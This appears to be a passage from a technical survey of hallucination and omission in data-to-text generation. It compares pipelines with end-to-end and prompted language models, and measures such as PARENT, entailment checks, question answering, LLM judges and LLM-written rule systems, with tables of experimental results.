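Noise in reference texts cannot affect rules that a developer wrote without them, but it does affect neural steps and templates taken from those texts, as in TR2. However, a neural pipeline often gets training pairs with fewer omissions as a side effect. Puduppully and colleagues extracted each training plan from the human report itself, so the second network rarely trained on a plan containing facts that the report left out. Rewriting a restaurant input to match its text does much the same thing. Some of the improvement credited to planning may therefore come from better-matched pairs.

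With additions, however, the plan only moves the problem to the wording step. A sentence about the next game stayed in the human report although nothing in the plan supported it, and the second network could learn to add such sentences as easily as an end-to-end generator could. Separate steps can still help once the data is cleaner, as they did in the filtered versions of Kasner and Dušek's system.

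With unfamiliar input, intermediate steps tend to make a system omit facts instead of inventing them, as happened with Ace Wilder. This reduces unsupported content, but the omissions are harder to notice than the errors of phrase-based translators. A reader can see that "Schaue by dich around" is wrong, but not that a fluent sentence is missing a fact. Avoiding both inventions and omissions requires someone to supply a rule or example for each new relation.

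Exposure bias remains in every neural step that generates a sequence. Using a separate plan for each sentence limits the damage, because errors in one sentence cannot carry over into the next. Pipelines also have a similar mismatch between steps, because the later networks usually train on correct plans but then receive predicted ones, which may contain errors they have never seen. In the basketball experiments this mismatch had little effect, since using plans taken from the human reports raised precision only slightly.

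In a pipeline, habitual phrases still cause errors mainly in the wording step, where a neural network can make mistakes even when the plan is correct. Hand-written templates prevent these errors. A neural wording step needs a check on the finished sentence, which an end-to-end generator can also use.

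## Measures that check a text against its input, 2019 to 2026

Older measures compared a text with its input data narrowly or not at all. Slot error rate needs patterns written by hand for each domain, relation generation precision needs an extractor trained for one sport, and BLEU does not use the input. Newer measures replace most of this manual work with word statistics or trained language models. Other researchers paid people to mark every error in a text, which provides a standard for testing the automatic measures.

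### PARENT

Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, wanted a measure that still works when reference texts contain facts that are not in the table. They used the WikiBio biographies, where this is common. Crowd workers who checked the references against the tables agreed only fairly well about what one can reasonably infer from a table.

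One example concerns the drummer Michael Dahlquist. His table gives Seattle, Washington as his birthplace but does not name a band, while the reference text calls him "a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". Three possible outputs all begin with his name and dates:

| How the output ends | BLEU | PARENT |
|---|---|---|
| "a drummer in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| "a drummer" | 0.71 | 0.82 |
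| "a drummer from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the false text first because its wording is closest to the reference. PARENT gives a credit to every sequence *g* of one to four words in the output:

credit(g) = 1 if g occurs in the reference, otherwise w(g)

Here w(*g*) is the share of the words in *g* that occur in the table. "Washington" is missing from the reference but occurs in the table, so it gets full credit. "Grateful" and "Dead" occur in neither, so they get no credit. Precision is the geometric mean of the average credit at each sequence length, as in BLEU.

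Recall has two parts, one for the reference and one for the table:

recall = (reference recall)^(1 − λ) · (table recall)^λ

Reference recall is the share of the reference's sequences that the output contains, with each sequence weighted by w(g). The word "Silkworm" has a weight of 0, so an output is not penalised for leaving it out. Table recall is the average share of each table entry's words that the output repeats in the same order. The constant λ sets the balance between the two recalls and averaged 0.6 on WikiBio. The final score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

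To validate PARENT, crowd workers made 8,800 comparisons between pairs of texts about 1,100 people, considering naturalness and informativeness as well as faithfulness. Across four very different systems, one of them template-based, the correlation with the workers' preferences was 0.91 for PARENT and 0.55 for BLEU. Across 13 settings of a single network, the figures were 0.76 and 0.41. ROUGE, a summarisation measure similar to BLEU, had a correlation of −0.59 across the same settings, so a developer who used it to choose a setting would tend to pick a worse one.

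These correlations are for averages over many texts. For single pairs of texts, PARENT's scores matched the worker's judgement only about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for BLEU and 50 per cent for chance. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, since only one worker judged each pair.

PARENT also has trouble with paraphrases. If the reference is "Cotto is a coffee shop near The Bakers", "Cotto is a café near The Bakers" and "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers" get the same score, because neither "café" nor "pub" occurs in the reference or the input. A second version of PARENT estimates w(g) from how often words occur together in the training pairs, and it might give the two sentences different scores.

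A fact that is missing from the input still gets full credit if it occurs in the reference. Dhingra and colleagues accept this because they consider a system unlikely to invent the same fact as the human writer. That is plausible for the name of a band, but much less so for a low price range or a team's next game, which networks learn to add because human writers often do.

### Entailment in both directions

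Dušek and Kasner (2020), in *Evaluating Semantic Accuracy of Data-to-Text Generation with Natural Language Inference*, evaluate generated text without reference texts. They use a classifier for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one text (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. The classifier returns a probability for each of these three labels. They use RoBERTa, a pretrained network that had already learned this task from general examples, without training it further.

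The classifier only reads text, so a template first turns each input fact into a sentence. For the restaurant data, they wrote eight templates. There is also a universal one, "The *predicate* of *subject* is *object*", for facts that have no template of their own. The measure then makes two kinds of check:

- With the generated text as the premise, each fact in turn is the hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable label, the text omits that fact.
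- With all the facts together as the premise, the generated text is the hypothesis. If entailment is not the most probable label, the text contains a hallucination.

The Cotto input gives two fact sentences, since the name is the subject of both. An ideal classifier would return these answers:

| Check | TGEN: adds a low price range | Gong: "a place" | Sheff2: "a pub" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the text entail "Cotto is a coffee shop"? | Yes | No | No |
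| Does the text entail "Cotto is near The Bakers"? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do both facts together entail the text? | No | Yes | No |
| Result | Hallucination | Omission | Omission and hallucination |

The measure detects all three errors and, unlike the slot error rate, distinguishes an invented price from a vague "place". It identifies which fact was omitted but not which was invented, because the second check evaluates the whole text at once, so a text with five inventions gets the same result as a text with one.

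Using the contradiction label to separate wrong values from additions would be risky. In one of the paper's examples, the input describes Blue Spice as a riverside pub, and the text says that you can bring your kids to Blue Spice in the riverside area. The classifier gave a probability of 0.87 that this contradicts "Blue Spice is a pub", although many pubs admit children. The measure avoids this problem because it depends only on whether entailment is the top label.

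The measure agreed with the organisers' matching script on 91 per cent of outputs from the restaurant challenge, or 85 per cent when it used only the universal template. On WebNLG, it agreed with crowd workers' ratings for a little over 75 per cent of texts. Dušek and Kasner then read 100 disagreements from each dataset and sided with the measure in 45 of the restaurant cases and 42 of the WebNLG ones, so neither the script nor the ratings were very reliable.

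On a smaller set of restaurant texts labelled by experts, the measure correctly identified whether a TGEN output had an error in 97.8 per cent of cases, and the script did so in 99.5 per cent. On texts by crowd workers, whose wording varies more, the figures were 70.0 and 88.5 per cent. The classifier inside TGEN's reranker was right for only 28 per cent of TGEN's outputs, mostly because it reported errors in correct texts. It could still be useful for reranking, which only requires it to find more errors in worse candidates.

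The measure made some mistakes in ordinary inference. It rejected "cheap" for a price of less than £20 and accepted "high restaurant" for a restaurant with high prices. But it also flagged the phrase "with full service", which the script ignored because service is not one of the eight attributes.

Basketball reports leave out most of their input, so Dušek and Kasner suggest testing them only for hallucinations, or checking them against only the facts in an explicit content plan. They had not tried either approach on long texts.

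### Asking questions of the text and the data

Rebuffel, Scialom and colleagues (2021), in *Data-QuestEval*, compare text and data by means of questions. One network writes questions with known answers from the input, and another tries to answer them from the generated text. A missing or different answer points to an omission or a wrong value. The same procedure in reverse, with questions from the text and answers from the input, finds additions. The score is an average over the questions *q*:

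score = (1 / number of questions) · Σ_q similarity(known answer, answer found)

In an example from WebNLG, the input contains the facts that James Craig Watson discovered the asteroid 101 Helena and died of peritonitis. According to a garbled text, he died in California. The question about where he died has no answer in the input, so it scores 0. TGEN's sentence about Cotto would fail in the same way if the network generated a question about the price range. The measure compares answers using numerical representations of words in context instead of exact matches, so "French" can count as a reasonable answer when the table gives France as the birthplace.

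Hardly any existing data had questions about tables, so Rebuffel and colleagues made their own. They used a network trained on questions about ordinary text to generate questions about the reference texts in a data-to-text collection. They then replaced each reference text with its table and trained the final networks on the resulting table-question-answer triples.

On 2,000 WebNLG texts, the score correlated at 0.74 with human ratings of meaning, compared with 0.64 for PARENT and 0.51 for BLEU. On WikiBio the correlations fell to 0.18, 0.10 and 0.08, and only the first was significant. PARENT had done far better on WikiBio in its own validation, but that validation compared averages for whole systems, and averaging largely cancels out the noise of individual texts.

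The way the training questions were made may explain part of the drop. If a WikiBio reference gives a date of birth that the table lacks, the answering network learns to supply a date anyway. It could then accept an invented date in a generated text, which is the error it should detect. The networks also have to suit the data. When the question networks were trained on restaurant descriptions, the correlation hardly changed on WebNLG but was no longer significant on WikiBio.

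### A classifier trained on damaged texts

Harkous and colleagues built a reranker for their system, DataTuner, and it can also serve as a measure. It is a version of RoBERTa that reads an input and a text together and chooses one of five labels: accurate, omission, repetition, hallucination or value error. They trained it on reference texts, labeled as accurate, and on copies with errors added automatically, such as an inserted sentence or a swapped value.

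On artificial errors of this kind, the classifier had an F1 score of 97 or 98 per cent on each of four datasets. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall.) For a harder test, two of the researchers labelled 480 pairs of inputs and texts by hand, 120 from each dataset, and compared their labels with those of the classifier and of existing matching scripts:

| Data | Classifier correct (%) | Script correct (%) |
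|---|---|---|
| WebNLG | 87.5 | 73.3 |
| Restaurants, cleaned | 89.2 | 75.0 |
| Video games | 92.5 | 88.3 |
| Graphs of sentence meaning | 90.8 | No script |

The two annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. The classifier's lead was significant on the first two datasets. These percentages do not apply to typical texts, because Harkous and colleagues deliberately included many cases on which the classifier and the script disagreed. This selection also explains why the restaurant script scored 75 per cent here after being almost perfect on TGEN's outputs.

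Scripts do badly when people rephrase the data, for instance by writing "UK" for "United Kingdom". The WebNLG script marked only 41 per cent of the human-written texts as accurate, while the classifier marked 95 per cent as accurate. But the classifier was trained to treat every reference text as accurate, so some of the texts it accepted will contain additions to the data.

The artificial errors are also cruder than real ones. For Cotto, swapping two values could produce "Cotto is a The Bakers near The Bakers", which is much easier to detect than "Cotto is a pub near The Bakers". An inserted sentence about another restaurant is easier to notice than three extra words about a low price range.

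A classifier can also overstate an improvement when developers use it both to select outputs and to score them. On WebNLG, reranking DataTuner's outputs with its classifier raised accuracy from 81.4 to 91.7 per cent, as measured by the same classifier. Crowd workers who judged a sample of 150 texts found a smaller gain, from 80 to 84 per cent.

### Marking errors by hand

None of these measures had a dependable human standard for long texts. Thomson and Reiter designed one for basketball reports of about 300 words. Three annotators mark every error and assign it to one of six categories:

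- a wrong number, including one written as a word;
- a wrong name, which covers people, teams, places and days of the week;
- another wrong word, such as "led" for a player who did not lead;
- a context error, where a statement is true but misleading, as when a text introduces an opposing player as if he belonged to the team it has just described;
- a statement that annotators cannot check, or not in a reasonable time;
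- anything else.

The researchers then combine the three versions by majority. Combining them takes about half an hour per text, in addition to the annotators' work, which costs around US$30 including fees. Annotators were also hard to find, since only 4 of the 18 crowd workers who attempted the qualifying test passed and 10 made no effort.

The annotators found 418 errors in 21 reports by three neural systems, an average of 20 per report. Thomson and Reiter think a published sports story should have fewer than one error. The errors included 184 wrong numbers, 105 wrong names and 80 other wrong words. Agreement on the categories was good (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.79), but for about a quarter of the errors one annotator had marked nothing, usually through oversight, so one careful reader is not enough to find every error.

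Annotators need conventions for counting errors. Suppose a report credits Lou Williams with 30 points and 6 rebounds that belong to Solomon Hill. Annotators could count this as one wrong name or two wrong numbers, and they choose the option that needs fewer corrections, which here is the name. The protocol does not count omissions. It also does not count guesses that happen to be correct, because it tests whether statements are true.

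Thomson and Reiter compared relation generation precision with the annotations and found that it detected only 34 per cent of the wrong numbers and 39 per cent of the wrong names. It also missed the frequent misuse of "double-double" (double figures in two statistics), a term the neural systems nearly always got wrong. A system can therefore have a reported precision above 90 per cent and still make many errors per text.

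A larger set of 60 reports, which Thomson and Reiter annotated for a competition in 2021, allows a rough comparison of architectures. The copying network of 2017 averaged about 24 errors per report and the network with a content plan about 19, so the plan seems to have helped. It was not the only way to reduce errors, since a third system without a plan, whose encoder grouped the statistics by player and team, averaged between 17 and 18. Its reports averaged fewer wrong numbers than the planning system's (5.5 against 7.9) but more context errors (1.7 against 0.6).

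### The 2021 accuracy shared task

The competition invited teams to find the same errors more cheaply. They could use the 60 annotated reports to develop their methods, and Thomson and Reiter tested them on 30 others, which contained 622 errors. Recall is the share of these errors that a method found, and precision is the share of its reported errors that were real:

| Entry | Method | Recall (%) | Precision (%) |
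|---|---|---|---|
| Laval University, hybrid | Program highlights suspects, one person decides | 84 | 88 |
| Charles University and Pompeu Fabra University | True sentences from rules, compared by a language model | 69 | 76 |
| National Institute of Japanese Literature | Rules and a classifier, with access to the human report | 52 | 49 |
| Laval University, program only | Table look-up and classifiers | 50 | 33 |
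| Eurecom | Turns claims into database queries | 8 | 31 |

The best automatic entry checked the reports of neural generators with an older kind of generator, which used hand-written rules to produce true sentences from the game data. For each sentence of a report, a program selected the most similar true sentences, and a language model compared them with the report's sentence and marked the wrong words. The entry found 78 per cent of the wrong numbers and 75 per cent of the wrong names, but only 51 per cent of the other wrong words.

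No automatic entry found any context errors, and all of them missed the same 84 errors. Only 27 of these were simple, such as giving one player's statistics to another. Another 26 involved comparisons, such as a claim that the Nets began well by "out-scoring the Kings 28-28". In 14 cases, a report called someone the "only other" player to reach ten points, and checking this requires looking up everyone else on the team and reading the earlier sentences. Thomson and Reiter warn that the more complex errors could become a larger share of the total as generators stop making simple ones.

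### Language models as judges

Large language models can mark errors without a separate program for each subject. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, gave models the data, the text and the same guidelines that human annotators received. For each error, the model returned the faulty words, a category and a reason. The data-to-text part of the study used 1,200 weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that other language models had written.

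Two annotators may mark different words for the same error, so the comparison gives partial credit. If *A* is the set of passages that the model marked and *a ∩ â* is the overlap between one of them and the matching human passage, measured in characters, then

precision = (1 / |A|) · Σ_a |a ∩ â| / |a|

Recall is calculated the same way, with the human passages in the denominators. Suppose the model marks "low price range" in TGEN's sentence and a person marks "with a low price range". Precision is 1, recall is 15/22, and F1 is about 0.81, although both have found the same error. F1 is uninformative for texts where either the model or the person marks nothing, so Kasner and colleagues use 1/(1 + n) instead, where *n* is the number of errors the other marked.

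In trials on 84 texts that the researchers had annotated themselves, Llama 3.3 had an F1 of 0.20 with the detailed guidelines and 0.11 without them. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to 0.09, because the model then often produced arguments against marking real errors. DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason before answering, scored 0.25 with the same guidelines.

Kasner and colleagues describe the agreement between models and people as moderate. But the crowd workers, who had passed a qualifying test, also disagreed a lot among themselves, and some models could match their level of agreement. The researchers examined the marked passages and found that the models made mistakes about as often as the workers did, at a fraction of the cost. The study's models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are now well out of date.

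A 2026 study, *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, used GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as judges on texts from five domains. Three of the researchers also annotated 240 of the texts by hand. Agreement depended heavily on the level of detail:

| Level | People with each other (Krippendorff's alpha) | GPT-5.1 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
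| Which words are wrong | 0.37 | 0.58 |
| Number of errors in a text | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Average errors for a system | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The two columns use different statistics, so only the rows are comparable. Both improve greatly when the errors are averaged over each system. GPT-5.1's averages correlated with the human averages at 0.73 to 0.94, depending on the domain, but each figure is based on only four systems and 12 inputs.

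The judges agreed least on additions, the passages that cannot be checked against the data. In the 240 texts, GPT-5.1 marked 80 such passages and Gemini marked 25. Their counts of facts that contradicted the data were proportionally closer, at 284 and 371. Over the full set of texts, the correlation between the two judges' counts per text was 0.68 for contradicted facts but only 0.26 for uncheckable ones. A reported hallucination rate can therefore change a lot with the choice of judge, even if the ranking of systems stays the same.

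The researchers in that study instructed the judge not to count omissions, so Gong's description of Cotto as "a place" would count as error-free. They tested coverage separately to check that systems had not reduced their errors by including less information. Judging thousands of texts cost about $500 in total, compared with $30 for a single text under the 2020 human protocol.

Better models may not remove all of this disagreement, because people also disagree about exactly which passages contain errors. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), the F1 between human annotators of translation errors was at most 0.51. Models and people agreed even less on most kinds of error. However, Qwen3.5-397B agreed with the human annotators about which sentences had no errors more than the annotators agreed with each other.

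### Smaller trained detectors

Running a large model on every output can be expensive, so other researchers train small ones for this task alone. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a detector with 8 billion adjustable weights that reads a document and a claim, writes an explanation, and labels the claim as faithful or hallucinated. A claim that the document neither supports nor contradicts counts as hallucinated, so TGEN's low price range would count too.

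Si and colleagues used a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to write explanations for existing labelled examples. They discarded examples with the wrong label and those whose explanation did not make the correct label more probable. They trained the detector on the rest, then used reinforcement learning on further examples, with one reward for each correct label and another if the detector's explanation led an untrained 8-billion-parameter model to the correct label.

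On 12 collections of documents and claims, FaithLens had an average F1 of 86.4 per cent, compared with 86.1 for GPT-5.2 and 80.7 for MiniCheck, an earlier detector. Although FaithLens had the higher average, GPT-5.2 scored higher on 7 of the 12 collections. Checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2.

The collections cover tasks such as summarising and answering questions from retrieved documents, so the scores may not carry over to data-to-text systems. To check a restaurant description, a developer would have to turn the slots into sentences, as Dušek and Kasner did. The detector also checks only whether the input supports the text, not the reverse. It can reject "pub" for a coffee shop, but it would accept "a place", because a coffee shop is a place.

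### Effects on the comparison of architectures

None of these measures uses information about how a generator works, but several give higher scores to a style that one design produces more easily. PARENT scores a text partly on how well it matches the reference, which helps networks that have learned to imitate such texts. Entailment is more reliable on conventional wording, which both templates and neural generators tend to produce.

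| Measure | What it needs | What it catches | Does it favour an architecture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARENT | Input and reference text | Wording found in neither; some omissions | Networks trained on the references, though less than BLEU does |
| Entailment | Input and sentence templates | Omissions, additions and wrong values | Neither clearly; it suits conventional wording |
| Data-QuestEval | Input and question networks trained on similar data | Errors that one of its questions happens to cover | Possibly networks trained on the same references |
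| DataTuner's classifier | Input and training pairs to damage | Omissions, additions, wrong values and repetitions | Any system that uses it as a reranker |
| Three-annotator protocol | Qualified people and about $30 per text | False or misleading statements, but not omissions | Neither, though it excuses lucky guesses |
| Best automatic entry of 2021 | Rules for the sport and annotated errors | Most wrong names and numbers | Unknown; the test included only neural systems |
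| LLM judge | Input, guidelines and a large model | Unsupported passages; omissions if the prompt asks for them | Unknown; the texts tested all came from language models |
| FaithLens | Input in the form of a document | Unsupported claims, but not omissions | Unknown |

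## Prompted language models and the rule systems they write, 2023 to 2026

A large language model can describe data without training for the task, using a prompt that contains the data and an instruction. For example, in *LLM Agents Implement an NLG System from Scratch*, Lango and Dušek (2025) gave Llama 3.3 a list of triples and asked for only a plain text description. Such a model is an end-to-end generator because it produces no explicit intermediate result between input and text. But it has not been trained on pairs of data and text from the task, so noise in those pairs should not affect it, and any additions it makes must have another cause.

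This reasoning fails if the test data was in the model's pretraining data, which is quite possible for WebNLG and the restaurant descriptions, since both have been online for years. Kasner and Dušek (2024), in *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, therefore built Quintd, a tool that collects new records from public sources. The records cover weather forecasts, phone specifications, sports results, health statistics and facts from Wikidata, according to the paper's conference poster. Three open models with 7 billion weights (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) wrote fluent texts from these records, but more than 80 per cent of the texts had at least one semantic error, according to both human annotators and GPT-4. The models are now long out of date, and the figure includes contradictions and misleading statements as well as additions.

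### Additions by newer models

In *Cross-Domain, Multi-Task Data-to-Text Generation without In-Domain Training Data*, published in August 2026, Song, Efimov-Zhang and Gardent ran newer models on the same 500 test inputs. GPT-4.1 was the strongest model that they prompted directly. GPT-5.1, the judge, found these errors in its texts:

| Domain | Texts with an error (%) | Errors per text | Uncheckable statements per text |
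|---|---|---|---|
| Wikidata facts | 11 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Ice hockey | 26 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Health statistics | 38 | 0.53 | 0.16 |
| Weather | 49 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Phones | 57 | 1.05 | 1.04 |

Uncheckable statements are additions to the data. In the example from the judge's instructions, a text calls an actor "popular" and "Indian" when the data has only an occupation and a date of birth. Additions make up about 70 per cent of GPT-4.1's errors overall, and almost all of its errors in three of the five domains.

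The errors of smaller models had a different make-up. These are GPT-5.1's counts per text, averaged over the five domains:

| Model, prompted directly | Contradicts the data | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion weights | 1.54 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.11 | 0.40 |

On these figures, stronger models contradict the data far less often but make nearly as many additions. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, however, both kinds of error fell by roughly half from the smallest Qwen3 model to the largest. Error rates also differed by judge. GPT-5.1 marked an error in 34 per cent of the largest Qwen3 model's phone descriptions, compared with 10 per cent for Gemini. The study reports Gemini's judgements only for the open models, so GPT-4.1's high rate of additions comes from GPT-5.1's judgements alone.

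Models add information that is not in the input even without any training on the task, so noisy reference texts are not the only source of these additions. Pretraining data include many phone reviews and match reports, from which a model learns what such texts usually contain.

### Training on better-matched pairs

Song and colleagues also trained the largest Qwen3 model on about 40,000 pairs from WebNLG before testing it on the five new domains. Its uncheckable statements fell from 0.35 to 0.08 per text, but its contradictions fell only from 0.50 to 0.41. In ice hockey reports, uncheckable statements fell from 0.54 to 0.01 per text. WebNLG's texts mostly state only what is in their triples, and the model apparently learned to do the same with other kinds of data.

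Training also shortened the model's hockey reports from an average of 75 tokens to 40 (a token is a word or part of one). GPT-5.1 gave the shorter reports 3.99 out of 5 for covering the important content, compared with 3.82 for the longer reports of the smallest untrained model, so the model probably cut mostly padding rather than important content.

Training data made a large difference. The same model made more errors in every domain after training on KELM-Q1, a collection of automatically constructed texts, than after training on WebNLG. In health statistics, it averaged 2.39 errors per text with KELM-Q1 and 0.43 with WebNLG. Training on the restaurant data gave about as few errors as WebNLG in three domains, but the coverage score for ice hockey was only 2.56. Song and colleagues suggest that the short restaurant inputs and texts lead a model to write briefly. The crowd workers' habit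 of skipping slots may also have contributed. The collections differ in size and subject, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of noise, but it fits the earlier evidence that additions and omissions in the training texts reappear in the output.

The smallest Qwen3 model got worse after the same WebNLG training. On weather data, its errors rose from 6.10 to 16.66 per text, and its texts became six times as long. It did much better when trained on example texts that a large model wrote from inputs in the new domains. To get more examples, Song and colleagues also had the large model describe parts of each input. A hockey record, for example, has eight blocks of data, which gives 255 non-empty selections. The best versions of the small model, trained on these examples and on some with values swapped or altered, made fewer errors than GPT-4.1 in every domain except weather.

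Three of the researchers checked the small model's texts for 12 inputs per domain. In three of the five domains, they found fewer errors in these texts than in the large model's. The small model's design had not changed, and it still generated text from data in one step. The study didn't test a pipeline or rule system, so it doesn't show whether one would have done even better on these inputs.

### Inputs that contradict pretraining

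WebNLG is a poor test of whether a pretrained network replaces facts in the input with remembered ones. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) tested this with facts about Czech and Slovak people, places and events. They made a second version of each input by replacing names, dates and numbers with others of the same type, and a third with fictional entities. Nine open models, several released in 2026, described the facts in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with around 25,000 speakers.

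Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, scored the texts from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. The best generator, gpt-oss-120b, averaged 4.96 and the weakest averaged 3.49. This gap arose mainly because the small models could barely write Upper Sorbian. Across all models, texts from the false inputs scored only 0.05 points lower than texts from the true ones.

Even that small difference may come from the judge. On a sample that the researchers scored themselves, Kimi's scores were higher than theirs by 0.35 points for true inputs and 0.16 for false ones. This bias is several times as large as the difference Kimi was used to measure. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which agreed less well with the human scores, put the penalty for false inputs at 0.18, so using it as the only judge would have made the effect look much stronger.

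The judges disagreed more about additions. For the two models with more than 100 billion weights, Kimi marked unsupported information in less than 1 per cent of texts, while DeepSeek marked it in 3 to 11 per cent, with the highest rate for inputs that the generator had classified as false. Kochelka and colleagues regard these labels as less stable than the scores. If Kimi's labels are roughly right, recent open models rarely invent anything when describing only a few triples. This would fit GPT-4.1's results, which were best on short lists of Wikidata facts.

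Still, some errors were clear cases of memorized facts replacing the input. When the input dated the Battle of White Mountain to 2013, Llama 4 Scout wrote 1620, the correct year. It also rejected 1848 as the release date of an album by the singer Karel Kryl because he had not yet been born. An explicit instruction to treat all triples as authoritative hardly changed the average scores.

### Putting the steps back

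Some developers have returned to explicit intermediate results, using a language model for part of the work. *EpiNarrate* (2026) describes a system that writes reports on epidemic projections. It interprets the user's prompt, extends the dataset, generates facts from it and selects the interesting ones. The facts must follow a grammar of permitted comparisons, so the system cannot produce a structurally invalid contrast. To give an invented example, such a grammar could prevent a comparison of deaths under one scenario with hospital admissions under another. As in a hand-built pipeline, the system chooses the facts before the narrative is written. If a language model writes the narrative, the wording can still go beyond those facts, as with the content plan for basketball.

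*The Challenge of Achieving Attributability in Multilingual Table-to-Text Generation with Question-Answer Blueprints* (2025) studies a model that first writes a plan, in the form of questions and answers, and then a text that follows it. A reader can inspect the plan, but it protects against hallucination less than a plan made of table records, because the model writes it in words and can give an answer that the table doesn't contain. The questions and answers used for training also come from the reference texts, so the plan can include details that appear in a reference but not in the table.

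Both papers cite experiments that predate prompted models, including the one on the basketball content plan, as evidence for planning. A direct test would give one current model the same data twice, once with a single prompt and once with a chain of prompts, and count additions and omissions in both sets of texts. Kasner and Dušek made a similar comparison of one, two and three steps in 2022, but they used much smaller networks trained for each step. Their results may not apply to models that make few errors on such short inputs.

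### Rules fitted to reference texts

A language model can also write the generator instead of the text. Warczyński, Lango and Dušek (2024), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Building Interpretable Rule-Based Data-to-Text Systems*, did this with Llama 3 and the WebNLG training pairs. For each pair that the existing rules did not fully cover, Llama wrote a short piece of Python code to produce the reference text from the triples. A program ran the code and accepted it if the output differed from the reference by at most five single-character edits (a Levenshtein distance of 5). If the code failed, Llama had two chances to correct it and then one chance to start over.

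The finished system needs no language model. It looks for a rule with exactly the predicates in the input, and if there is none, it splits the input into the largest groups that it has rules for. If a predicate has no rule, the system writes "subject predicate object". The training pairs produced 3,408 rules, and Llama added about 110,000 more for predicate combinations that it had to invent examples for.

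Five experts then checked the texts for 75 inputs from familiar domains. They found major hallucinations, meaning facts that the data did not support, in 13 per cent of the rule system's texts (about ten), 7 per cent of those by Llama 3 with a direct prompt (about five), and 33 per cent of those by BART trained on WebNLG. Omission rates were 8, 7 and 19 per cent respectively.

Warczyński and colleagues suspect that errors accumulated, because Llama had invented many of the reference texts and could also make mistakes in the code. But removing the 110,000 extra rules barely changed the automatic scores, which suggests that few test inputs depended on them. Another possible explanation is the acceptance test. Suppose the human reference for Cotto ended with "and is cheap", although the input had no price. Code that left those words out would fail because its output differed from the reference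 by more than five characters, while code that printed them for every coffee shop would pass. TR2's templates in the restaurant challenge had picked up additions in the same way, and WebNLG's human texts also contain additions.

An experienced Python programmer repaired five of the hallucinated examples without AI tools, in three minutes each on average, and the automatic scores did not fall. That is quick for a single rule, but the system has more than 113,000 rules, and the same unsupported phrase may occur in many others.

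### Rules written without reference texts

Lango and Dušek removed the reference texts from the process. Their second system starts only from the triples and divides the programming among five agents, which are mostly the same language model with different instructions:

- The test engineer makes up sample inputs until at least three of them cover each predicate.
- The software architect lists the functions that the program needs and what each should do.
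- The software engineer writes the functions one at a time.
- The evaluator runs the program on the samples and asks Llama 3.3 whether each text expresses all the facts and adds nothing. It stops after five failures.
- The code analyst examines the failures and calls either for new versions of particular functions or for a new design.

The cycle repeats until the program passes every test, up to a limit of 10 rounds for GPT-4.1 and 25 for the open models. Lango and Dušek ran the process three times with each model and kept the program that passed the most tests.

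WebNLG needed 16 programs, one for each subject area, averaging 168 lines. A typical program groups the triples by subject, attaches some of them as modifiers, builds a clause from each group and turns the clause into a sentence. The models therefore wrote small pipelines, with much the same steps that human developers had used for decades. GPT-4.1's programs took 7 seconds to describe the WebNLG test set on an ordinary processor, while Llama 3.3 took 6,360 seconds on a graphics processor.

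Six experts checked 100 outputs from each of three systems. The table gives the percentage of texts with each kind of fault:

| | Minor hallucinations | Major hallucinations | Omissions | Disfluencies | Repetitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on WebNLG | 22 | 40 | 25 | 20 | 8 |
| Llama 3.3, direct prompt | 7 | 5 | 6 | 22 | 2 |
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 19 | 2 |

The rules produced no major or minor hallucinations and omitted facts no more often than Llama did. Llama produced major hallucinations in only five texts, and if both systems were equally prone to them, all five would still come from the same system about one time in 16. Llama's seven minor hallucinations, such as misspelt names, make the difference more convincing. Finding none in 100 texts is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, and Lango and Dušek warn that the rules may still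 produce false statements.

BART seems to be a weak baseline. In the 2020 WebNLG challenge, an entry that used BART had the highest relevance score in familiar domains, which is hard to reconcile with major hallucinations in a third of texts. Both rule-writing studies used the smaller version of BART, and their experts may have been stricter than the crowd workers of 2020. The comparison with Llama is therefore more informative about current end-to-end generators than the 40 per cent figure.

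Two professional programmers tested whether people could understand the code. For each of 25 texts, they had to find the line that had produced a particular word. They found it every time, in under 10 seconds on average. They also repaired every omission the experts had marked, and almost no repair took longer than five minutes.

Unlike the prompted model, a rule program handles new facts only if they use the predicates it was written for, in the same form. On the GEM 2024 data, some programs crashed because the dates had a different format. Adding a relation means running the agents again or writing a rule by hand, as UPF-FORGe required, though the agents greatly reduce the work.

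### Llama 3.3 as competitor and judge

The GEM 2024 test sets, from a shared task on data-to-text generation and summarisation, check how generators cope with unusual facts. One has true facts, one has fictional entities, and one has the true facts with their names switched, which makes them false. Llama 3.3 judged whether each text contained facts that were not in the input. The table shows the percentage of texts with additions:

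| | WebNLG | True facts | Fictional | Switched names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART, trained on WebNLG | 51.0 | 52.7 | 58.0 | 61.3 |
| Llama 3.3, direct prompt | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 | 20.9 |
| Rules written by GPT-4.1 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 6.9 |
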